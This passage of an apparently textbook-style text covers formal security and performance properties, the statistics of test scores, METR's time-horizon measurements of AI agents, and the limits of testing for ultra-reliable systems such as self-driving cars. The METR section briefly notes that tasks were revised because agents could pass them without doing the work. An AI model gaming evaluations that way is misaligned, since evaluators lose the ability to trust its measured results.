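Requirements of this kind can also fail when programmers turn a design into a program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that allows a program to output 0, 1, or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design meets a requirement that only concerns which outputs are possible. But a programmer may implement the design by always outputting the secret bit, and the program then reveals the secret. This implementation only removes some of the runs the design allowed, and removing runs can never violate an ordinary property or a k-safety hyperproperty.

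The design would leak even without the programmer's choice. If the system picks one of the three options at random with equal probability, its output matches the secret bit two times out of three. Probabilistic noninterference rules this out by requiring each public outcome to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

### Classifying the three aims

Clarkson and Schneider found that confidentiality, integrity and availability do not correspond to safety and liveness. The requirements below, for a connected car, show that how a requirement is classified depends heavily on its wording.

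| Aim | Requirement | Formal type |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The car never installs software without a valid signature. | Safety |
| Integrity | The car eventually replaces a corrupted map. | Liveness |
| Integrity | Radio messages never influence the braking. | Neither; 2-safety |
| Availability | The car answers every unlocking request within one second. | Safety |
| Availability | The car eventually answers every unlocking request. | Liveness |
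| Availability | The mean response time over all runs is at most one second. | Neither |
| Confidentiality | The status bit never depends on the alarm setting. | Neither; 2-safety |

The requirement about radio messages is noninterference in the opposite direction from confidentiality. It forbids untrusted information from flowing to trusted outputs, whereas confidentiality forbids secret information from flowing to public ones. To show that the car violates the requirement, a tester needs two runs with the same camera pictures but different radio messages, in which the car brakes differently.

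A limit on the mean response time across all runs is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, because a slow run may be acceptable if enough other runs are fast. No finite set of recorded runs can refute the requirement, since the system might have many fast runs that nobody has recorded. If the manufacturer instead limits the mean within each run, the requirement becomes an ordinary property.

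Engineers can sometimes protect confidentiality with a safety property that is stricter than necessary. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system must not write to the network after reading from a file. A single run can show that the system broke this rule, so a program can monitor for violations during operation. However, the rule also forbids messages that have nothing to do with the file.

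The three aims also overlap. A system that prevents somebody from reading a value keeps it confidential and makes it unavailable to that person.

### Why a low failure rate does not stop an attacker

Safety engineers often accept a failure if it is improbable enough, as the integrity levels of IEC 61508 illustrate. The probability depends on which inputs the system meets in ordinary use. Let p(x) be the probability of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if x makes the system fail and 0 if it does not. The failure rate per input is then

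Σ p(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. An attacker does not draw inputs from p. If there is a bad input that the attacker can find and send, the attacker sends that one, and the system fails with certainty. The relevant quantity is the maximum of f over the inputs within the attacker's reach, and this can be 1 however small the sum is.

Suppose each radio message to the car contains a nine-digit number, and exactly one of the billion possible numbers makes the brake controller crash. If the car receives a hundred messages containing random numbers each day, the controller will crash about once every 27,000 years. A tester who tries a million random numbers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the fault.

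An attacker can buy a car of the same model and send it a thousand messages a second in a garage. At that rate, trying all billion numbers takes less than 12 days. With a copy of the program, the attacker may find the number sooner by reading the code that handles it. The attack then works on the first attempt on every car of that model. Attackers can also search for pictures that the camera's neural network gets wrong, although there are far too many to try them all.

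Past experience is also a poor guide to how often an attacker will cause a failure. A car model may go ten years without a particular failure, then have thousands in the week after someone publishes a way to trigger it. Duplicating parts helps less against an attacker than against wear. Two brake sensors rarely wear out in the same hour, so a spare gives good protection. But two controllers with the same software both crash on the same message. If engineers give them different software, the attacker has to find a bad message for each, but can then send both at once.

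Measuring the failure rate still gives the car's owner a good idea of the risk from accidents. The rate bounds the risk from attack only if the attacker can do no better than send random messages, and a threat model would have to include that limit on the attacker.

### Security relative to the attacker's resources

One might object that perfect security is unattainable, since employees take bribes, thieves steal keys, and a determined attacker can take a car apart. If every real system violates a requirement that something never happen, defining such a requirement seems to have little point.

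Cryptographers deal with this by including the attacker's resources in the definition. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a trillion keys a second, an attacker would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A 40-bit key would last about one second. Since an attacker may also guess the right key by luck, a typical claim has the form:

*No attacker who performs at most t steps of computation succeeds with a probability greater than ε.*

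The definition must also specify what the attacker can observe and do. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted, and in a chosen-ciphertext attack they can also have encrypted messages decrypted. The attacker then picks two new messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to guess which it is. The cipher is secure against that kind of attack if no attacker within the computing limit guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Clarkson and Schneider mention that such definitions are also hyperproperties.

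For some narrow requirements, perfection is attainable. Suppose the sender and receiver of a one-bit message share a random key bit. The sender transmits the message unchanged if the key is 0 and reversed if it is 1. Whatever the message is, an eavesdropper sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so even unlimited computing power reveals nothing. Clarkson and Schneider state this requirement, perfect indistinguishability, as

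Pr(Enc(m₁) = c) = Pr(Enc(m₂) = c)

for all messages m₁ and m₂ and every encrypted text c. The price is a fresh key bit for every bit of the message. The scheme also does nothing for integrity. An attacker who can alter the transmission can reverse the bit and so turn "brake" into "do not brake" without knowing which of the two the sender meant.

Stating security relative to resources answers the objection, but it has drawbacks. The figure for the 128-bit key holds only if nobody knows a much faster method than trying all the keys, and mathematicians have not ruled out such a method for the ciphers in common use. Computers also get faster, so a safe value of t can become unsafe. Engineers also have to settle the threat model before the test, as they do the domain assumptions.

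The earlier requirement for the braking car was that an attacker with a radio but no access to the hardware never gets the controller to accept a false distance. This limits what the attacker can do but not how much effort they can put in. An engineer would have trouble choosing a limit on effort. Cryptographers can count a cipher's keys, but nobody can calculate how many hours an expert needs to find a mistake in the car's software that its own engineers have missed.

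## Performance properties: speed, cost and accuracy

Performance is a matter of degree. A car either hits an obstacle or doesn't, but its network might process six, ten or forty images a second. Such a measurement becomes a property only when somebody sets a limit. The resulting property can closely resemble a safety requirement. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis lists reasonable resource use and performance above a threshold among the goals an agent must always maintain, along with avoiding collisions.

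Some performance properties apply to a group of systems as a whole. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis gives the absence of congestion as a performance property of self-driving traffic. Cars that each drive safely and head correctly for their own destinations may still cause a traffic jam, so tests of single cars cannot show that the roads will stay clear.

### Latency, throughput and load

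Latency is the time between a request and its response. Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per unit of time. Suppose the braking car handles each picture in three stages: the camera reads it out, the network estimates the distance, and the controller decides. Each stage takes 100 milliseconds, and a new picture enters a stage as soon as the last one leaves. The throughput is ten pictures a second, but the latency is 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 14 metres per second covers 4.2 metres. A requirement of ten pictures a second therefore does not limit how old an estimate is when the controller acts on it.

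Utilisation is the share of time a resource is busy. If the network needs 80 milliseconds of computing per picture and processes ten pictures a second, the computer is busy 80% of the time. Energy is power multiplied by time, so if that computer draws 50 watts while it works, each picture takes 4 joules. Cost per task is the total money spent, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. If an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, a completed task costs $5 on average, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

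A simple equation known as Little's law connects latency and throughput:

L = λW

Here λ is the average number of requests that arrive per second, W is the average time each request spends in the system, and L is the average number in progress. If 100 requests arrive per second and each takes 2 seconds, an average of 200 are in progress.

To see why, imagine that each request pays one cent for every second it spends in the system. With L requests present on average, the operator earns L cents a second. The operator's income is also λW cents a second, because λ requests arrive each second and pay an average of W cents each, so L = λW. The law holds even if requests arrive irregularly, as long as the system keeps up with them in the long run. Engineers use it to size equipment. For example, a server with memory for only 150 requests at once, each taking 2 seconds, can complete at most 75 a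 second.

Keeping equipment busy saves money but lengthens the queue. In the simplest textbook model, requests arrive at random moments and their processing times vary randomly around a mean S. At utilisation ρ, the mean latency is S/(1 − ρ). With S at 80 milliseconds, it is 160 milliseconds at 50% utilisation, 800 milliseconds at 90%, and 8 seconds at 99%. The car's computer can run at 80% without any queue because its pictures arrive at regular intervals and each takes about the same time. A company that serves a language model to the public cannot make its customers' requests arrive at regular intervals or take the same time to process.

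### Means and percentiles

Suppose 98 of 100 requests take 0.1 seconds and the other two take 10 seconds. The mean is about 0.3 seconds, although no request took 0.3 seconds. A service that answers every request in 0.3 seconds has almost the same mean, but its users never wait 10 seconds.

Engineers therefore also report percentiles. The 99th percentile of latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish. In this example, it is 10 seconds, while the 50th percentile, or median, is 0.1 seconds. Rare slow requests matter more when a task needs many requests. If a web page depends on 50 such requests and each independently has a 2% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

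Costs can be just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of coding agents by the company's researchers. In October, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The mean must have been at least $3,260, since a tenth of the researchers used $23,000 or more and another four tenths used at least $2,400. Since September, the 90th percentile had risen by 105% and the median by 62%, so a budget based on the median would have fallen further short of actual use.

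A percentile limit still doesn't restrict the cases beyond it. If a car processes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and meets its latency limit at the 99th percentile, up to 360 responses an hour may be late by any amount, and they may all fall within the same minute. A limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty (see the table of security requirements), so one slow run can't show that a system violates it. A deadline for every picture is stricter and simpler, because one late response is enough to show a violation.

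### Deadlines and worst-case execution time

In the braking proof, the brakes acted at the moment of the controller's decision. A real car keeps moving at full speed while its camera, network and controller do their work. At 14 metres per second, every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. With a delay of τ seconds, the condition for stopping in time becomes

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

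The controller in the proof keeps its speed if the gap is at least 21 metres, which leaves no time for processing. From exactly 21 metres, the car reaches its next decision with 14 metres to go and needs all 14 to stop. Raising the threshold to 23 metres gives the car 2 spare metres, which it covers in 143 milliseconds, so processing can take up to that long.

Starting to brake within 140 milliseconds of taking the picture is now a safety requirement as well as a performance requirement. If the response takes 300 milliseconds, as in the three-stage example, a car that takes the decisive picture 16 metres from the obstacle starts to brake at 11.8 metres and hits it at about 5.5 metres per second, or 20 km/h. The car hits the obstacle because it brakes too late, even though the network estimated the distance correctly and the controller made the right decision.

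Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it counts as a failure, and soft if a late answer is still useful, but less so, as with a film recommendation. Sifakis makes the related point that comparing two systems only by their outputs may not distinguish a fast system from one too slow to be useful in practice.

To show that a program meets a hard deadline, an engineer needs its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor for any input and any starting state of the hardware. Timing many test runs doesn't provide this, because the longest observed time may not be the longest possible. Engineers can instead calculate an upper bound. They trace the paths through the program, including the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, use a model of the processor to work out how long each piece of code can take, and add up the times along the slowest path. If a controller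 needs 3 milliseconds plus 0.2 for each object in view, its list of objects must have a maximum length for a bound to exist. With a maximum of 50 objects, the bound is 13 milliseconds.

Modern processors make the worst-case running time difficult to calculate. A value stored in the processor's cache can arrive many times sooner than one from main memory, and an engineer who cannot prove that the value will be in the cache must assume the longer time. The resulting bound may be far longer than any running time that occurs on the road, in which case the manufacturer pays for a faster computer than the car normally needs.

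The running time of a typical image network is easier to analyse than that of much ordinary software, because the network performs the same arithmetic whatever the picture shows. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so its running time depends on the answer's length and can be bounded only if that length has a maximum.

If the camera takes at most 30 milliseconds, the network 80 and the controller 13, the total is 123, which leaves 17 milliseconds for the brakes to respond. This total is correct only if nothing else can delay the three programs. If the computer also runs the car's navigation display, the engineer has to add the longest delay the display can cause.

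### Accuracy, missed obstacles and false alarms

The simplest measure of performance in the machine-learning sense is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. It can be a poor guide when the important cases are rare.

When obstacles are rare, a network that detects most of them can be less accurate than one that never reports any. Suppose one picture in a thousand shows an obstacle. A network that always answers "no obstacle" is 99.9% accurate, making 100 errors in 100,000 pictures. A network that detects 95% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the empty pictures would miss 5 obstacles and raise about 100 false alarms, making about 105 errors.

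Engineers therefore count the two kinds of error separately. A false negative is an obstacle that the network misses, and a false positive is an alarm for an obstacle that isn't there. The false negative rate here is 5% of obstacles, and the false positive rate is 0.1% of empty pictures. About half of all alarms are false, but this share can't be calculated from the two rates alone because it also depends on how rare obstacles are. At ten pictures a second, a car that braked hard at every alarm would brake for nothing about once every 100 seconds on average.

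Most networks output a score between 0 and 1, and the engineer chooses the score above which the car brakes. A lower threshold catches more obstacles and raises more false alarms. Choosing it sensibly requires knowing what the scores mean. A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the pictures with a score of 0.8 do contain an obstacle. Formally, with Y equal to 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise,

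Pr(Y = 1 | score = q) = q

for every score q that the model gives. To check this, a tester can sort the pictures into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of obstacles.

Suppose a collision is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Braking then causes less expected harm than driving on whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1%. If the network is overconfident, so that 5% of the pictures it gives a 0.5% probability of an obstacle actually contain one, the car will drive on when it should brake.

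Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In this example, one picture in a thousand shows an obstacle, so a network that gives every picture a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish pictures with obstacles from those without. A network may also be calibrated over all pictures but badly overconfident in fog.

Accuracy and speed often conflict, since a larger network may make fewer mistakes but take longer. A requirement should therefore set limits for both on the same network and the same computer. Otherwise, a manufacturer could report the accuracy of a large network and the speed of a small one. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware and software, requires the network being timed to reach a minimum accuracy. In its test that imitates a busy server, a throughput result counts only if nearly all requests finish within a time limit.

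### The sampling error of a score

A test score is an estimate from a sample. If a model gets a share p of n independent test items right, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 95% on 1,000 items is about ±1.4 percentage points, so models that score 95% and 96% may be equally good. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many items.

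When two models take the same test, comparing their results item by item is more informative than comparing their total scores. Suppose the second model corrects 12 of the first model's errors and makes 2 new ones, so it gets 10 more items right. If it instead corrects 30 errors and makes 20 new ones, it also gets 10 more items right, but this is much weaker evidence that it is better.

The formula gives too narrow an interval when the items resemble one another. A thousand pictures from ten drives contain far less information than a thousand pictures from a thousand drives. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has this problem because its roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families. To calculate its intervals, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and measures how much the result varies.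 Even a correct interval covers only the random variation from sampling, and does not account for test items that differ from the work people want done or for a wrong answer key.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes a widely quoted score for AI agents called the time horizon. METR defines the length of each task in its suite as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It is expressed in minutes or hours, but it measures task difficulty, not the agent's speed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

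Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same attempts at the same suite of tasks, and only the required success rate differs.

METR gives the formula that connects such figures. If h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with length, the horizon at success rate p is

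h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. The two published figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. With a steeper curve where β is 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 7 seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

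The level of reliability that matters depends on the use. Someone who can easily check results and try again may accept a 50% success rate if a second attempt has a real chance of succeeding, but often it doesn't. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

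The fitted curve can distort the score. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

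The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes almost all of this drop to a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

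A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the test. METR changed its harness at the same time, and compared the old and new harnesses on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes with one and 164 with the other, but the intervals overlapped widely. In a task-by-task comparison, the difference was statistically significant for two of the five models. METR attributes only a small part of the overall changes to the harness.

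The human times behind the scale are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is more reliable than any single score. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the analysis could not test and that might change the growth rate.

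Even the growth rate needs careful interpretation, because equal multiples do not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a slight loss of ability could reduce an 80% horizon from 27 minutes to a few minutes.

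Even with these corrections, it is unclear how well agents do ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is seldom true of a job. OpenAI estimates that on its own research tasks of two to four hours, agents' success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Its estimates by kind of work range from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users, so a manager couldn't use a single percentage to decide which of these jobs to hand over.

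The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts estimates based on METR's benchmark at 41 and 33 times as long. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a different index and METR's task lengths reflect skilled people who are new to the task. A specialist who knows the project may finish several times faster. By Naam's account, that difference would explain a factor of up to ten, which still leaves a sizeable gap.

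METR has since begun to test less clear-cut work, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's researchers had to score the designs themselves and considered none of them useful.

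## What proof and testing can establish

A tester can estimate a network's accuracy on pictures like those in the sample, to within a stated margin of error. The claim "This car never hits a stationary obstacle" is harder to test, because no number of test drives without a collision can confirm it, though a single collision would refute it. Sifakis therefore holds that tests can only falsify safety and security properties, and that passing the tests establishes only "a certain degree of validity".

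An engineer can make a safety requirement easier to test by weakening "never" to "less than once in a given number of hours", which turns it into a claim about a rate. This doesn't work for security, since an attacker picks the inputs.

### What a proof adds

A proof covers every run of a model, while test drives cover only some of a car's possible runs. But the braking proof left out processing time, so a real car with the same threshold could still have crashed.

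Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regard this kind of mismatch as the more fundamental of two problems with proofs. The other is that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, which they expect better techniques to reduce. Bridge engineers also work from models that differ from the real thing, but they can add a margin, for example by designing for twice the expected load. Software rarely has a quantity like load. The brake controller that crashes on one number in a billion is under no more stress from that number than from any other, so an engineer has nothing to add a margin to.

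The requirements can also be wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its specification. The industry does this checking mostly with code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, and uses very little formal proof. The paper traces failures to the earlier step of deciding what the system must do. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented those crashes, nor would it have helped at Warsaw.

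### Sifakis's testing framework

When no adequate model exists, only tests are left, and Sifakis sets out what would make them rigorous. He describes a test as an experiment on a system S in a context C. The tester supplies an input x and observes an output y:

y = C[S](x)

The property is a predicate P(x, y), a condition that is true or false of each pair of input and output. For the braking car, x might consist of the starting speed, the obstacle's position and the weather. The output y is the sequence of speeds and gaps that follows, and P(x, y) is true if the gap is never zero while the car is moving. Testing then goes as follows:

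1. A generator picks a test case t from the possible inputs.
2. The system runs on t and produces a run r.
3. The oracle evaluates P(t, r) and gives a verdict.

The claim "S satisfies P" means that P(t, r) is true for every test case t and every run r that t can produce. Testers can try every case only if the system has no memory and a finite number of inputs, as with some simple circuits. Otherwise they have to choose which cases to run, and the framework uses two functions to evaluate that choice.

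The *efficiency function* gives each set T of test cases a number eff(T) between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the behaviour relevant to P the set explores. The *score function* takes the test cases and the resulting runs R and gives sc(T, R), a measure of how likely the system is to satisfy P. For ordinary software, the efficiency might be the percentage of lines of code that the tests execute, and the score might be the percentage of tests passed. Sifakis requires three things of these functions:

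- **Monotonicity:** if T₁ ⊆ T₂, then eff(T₁) ≤ eff(T₂). Adding tests never lowers the efficiency.
- **Consistency:** if P does not distinguish two test cases, they are equally efficient.
- **Reproducibility:** if eff(T₁) = eff(T₂), then sc(T₁, R₁) and sc(T₂, R₂) are similar. The result must not depend on which of two equally efficient test sets somebody happened to use.

Reproducibility is the hardest to achieve. Suppose engineers divide the car's operating conditions into 20 combinations of five speed ranges and four kinds of weather, and measure efficiency by the share of combinations tested. One team tests the ten combinations with clear or cloudy skies and sees no collisions. Another tests the ten with rain or fog and sees collisions in three. Both test sets have an efficiency of 50%, but their scores differ widely, so the share of combinations is a poor measure of efficiency for this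 car.

The consistency requirement is poorly defined. Sifakis counts two test cases as equivalent if P has the same truth value for both. Taken literally, for a system that always responds to the same input in the same way, this puts all passing tests in one class and all failing tests in another, and nobody knows a test's class before running it. All passing tests would also have to be equally efficient, but they aren't if efficiency is measured by line coverage, because one may execute ten lines and another a thousand. He probably uses "equivalent" more loosely, for cases with no difference that matters to the oracle's verdict. That reading fits his remark that adversarial examples (inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference) contradict the framework because equivalent cases get different scores.

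In practice, testers guess which cases are equivalent and try one from each group. They might assume that a controller which brakes correctly at 14 metres per second also does so at 14.1. A programmer can check this guess for a hand-written controller by reading the code, but nobody can check it that way for a neural network. Testers can instead use metamorphic testing, in which they run pairs of cases that should produce the same result and look for a difference. A car fails such a test if it brakes for a pedestrian who crosses from right to left but not in the mirror image of the scene.

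In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis reports simulator experiments showing that AI driving systems can cope with hard cases and still fail easier ones. For example, a car may get through a busy junction and then fail at the same junction after testers remove some of the other vehicles. Testing only the hardest cases, a popular shortcut, is therefore not enough for these systems.

### The evidence available for six kinds of system

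Sifakis compares six systems according to how well his framework applies to them. The question marks are his.

| System | Property | Method for choosing tests | Oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Coverage based on a mathematical model | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Coverage based on a mathematical model | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive |
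| Population | Response to a vaccine | Statistical design of clinical trials | Expert who analyses the data | Statistical |
| Image classifier | Tells cats from dogs | ? | Person with unambiguous criteria | Statistical? |
| Simulated self-driving cars | Formal rules, such as traffic rules | ? | Automated analysis of runs | Statistical? |
| ChatGPT | Right answers to questions | ? | Person with subjective criteria | None that is objective |

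"Conclusive" is too strong for the first two rows. Newton's theory had passed more than a century of tests when astronomers found a drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory could not explain. The evidence for the flight controller is conclusive only if the model is accurate.

The vaccine is a more useful comparison for AI. Nobody has a mathematical model of how millions of people will respond to an injection, but statisticians know how to divide a population by age and health and sample each group in proportion. Testers of image classifiers and self-driving cars have an oracle but no comparable sampling method. For cars, nobody has a complete list of the kinds of situation they will meet and how often each occurs. Sifakis therefore rejects the argument that a car is safe because it has driven 10 billion miles in simulation. Its maker would first have to show how the simulated miles correspond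 to real ones.

He bases his verdict on ChatGPT on the lack of both an exact specification and a sampling method. He makes an exception for parts of language with a rigorous meaning. This exception matters because people often ask language models for computer programs, which an automatic oracle can run and check. Even for those requests, the tester needs a representative sample.

### The rule of three

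Suppose that a tester does have a representative sample, and that the system runs for n hours without a failure. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of what happened before, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The tester can work out the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

Any higher failure rate would make a record without failures even less likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a car has driven for 1,000 hours without a collision, we can be 95% confident that its collision rate is at most three per 1,000 hours.

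For life-critical systems, Sifakis mentions a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving continuously would need 34 years. Large fleets need such strict targets because they accumulate many operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure during 30 years of service.

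Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also examine two ways to reduce the testing needed.

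One approach is to keep fixing the faults that tests reveal and extrapolate the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the trend suggests that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last of these would alone take about 340,000 years. It would take so long because faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

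The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A tester would need about as many hours as before to find out how often three particular versions fail together.

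A system that acts rarely can be tested much faster than it runs in use. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. The braking car's network gets ten pictures a second, so its testers cannot save time in this way.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker needs

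3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Many good cars would fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would have a 26% chance of causing at least one. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

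### Updates and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate. A manufacturer that changes the software during the 275 million miles has tested several systems. If ten versions each drove 27.5 million miles without a death, the latest version's own record gives an upper bound of about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, which may be much worse than the old one, so the manufacturer can't assume that each version was an improvement on the one before. The manufacturer hoped to avoid a long test, but running the new version for a long time without a failure is the most direct way to gain confidence in a fix.

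A change in conditions has a similar effect. A car with a clean record in Arizona may never have been driven in snow. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Companies that build products on somebody else's language model may not control its updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the supplier may change the model without notice. The company may then not know that the configuration it tested is no longer the one in use.

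### What earlier evidence can add

It would be wasteful to ignore everything known about a car before its first test drive. Bayesian statistics offers a way to include it: an assessor states how probable each failure rate seems beforehand, then revises these probabilities in the light of the tests. Littlewood and Strigini first work out the case of an assessor who starts with no opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

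t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the system has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Somebody who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure has to watch a billion hours first.

A good record with earlier products gives limited assurance about a new one. If a company has used the same development method for ten products and all ten met their targets, an assessor who started with no opinion about the method should put the chance that the next one will meet its target at 11/12. A one in twelve chance of missing the target is far too high for a brake controller, and the calculation is valid only if the eleventh product resembles the other ten.

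An assessor with strong opinions can reach almost any conclusion by starting from a suitable belief. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this by having the assessor state only the beliefs that evidence can support. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the required rate is p, and the assessor's only belief is that, with probability θ, the true rate is no higher than some lower figure ε. The least favourable assumption is that a good car fails at exactly the rate ε and a bad one at a rate just above p, where a bad car has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the car meets the requirement is then at least

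θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Take RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as p and a tenth of that as ε. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is this good, 76 million miles are enough to reach 95%. At 50% beforehand, it takes 300 million, which is more than the rule of three requires. (The two figures of 95% have different meanings. The Bayesian one is the probability that the car is safe enough, whereas the rule of three concerns how often cars that are not safe enough would pass.)

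The starting belief of 90% needs evidence of its own. After an update, the old version's record can support it if the engineers show that they changed only the navigation display. That record is much weaker support if they retrained the network, since the new network may behave differently on any picture. When the target failure rate is extremely low, nearly all the confidence has to come from such arguments. With a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, for example, 11 years of running without a failure barely change a starting belief of 90%.

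Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood began asking how Airbus could claim as fact that it had met a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight. Strigini acknowledges that scheduled air travel did become very safe. A system can therefore be extremely reliable before anyone can demonstrate it, but the regulator has to decide without that knowledge whether to let it operate.

### Safety cases

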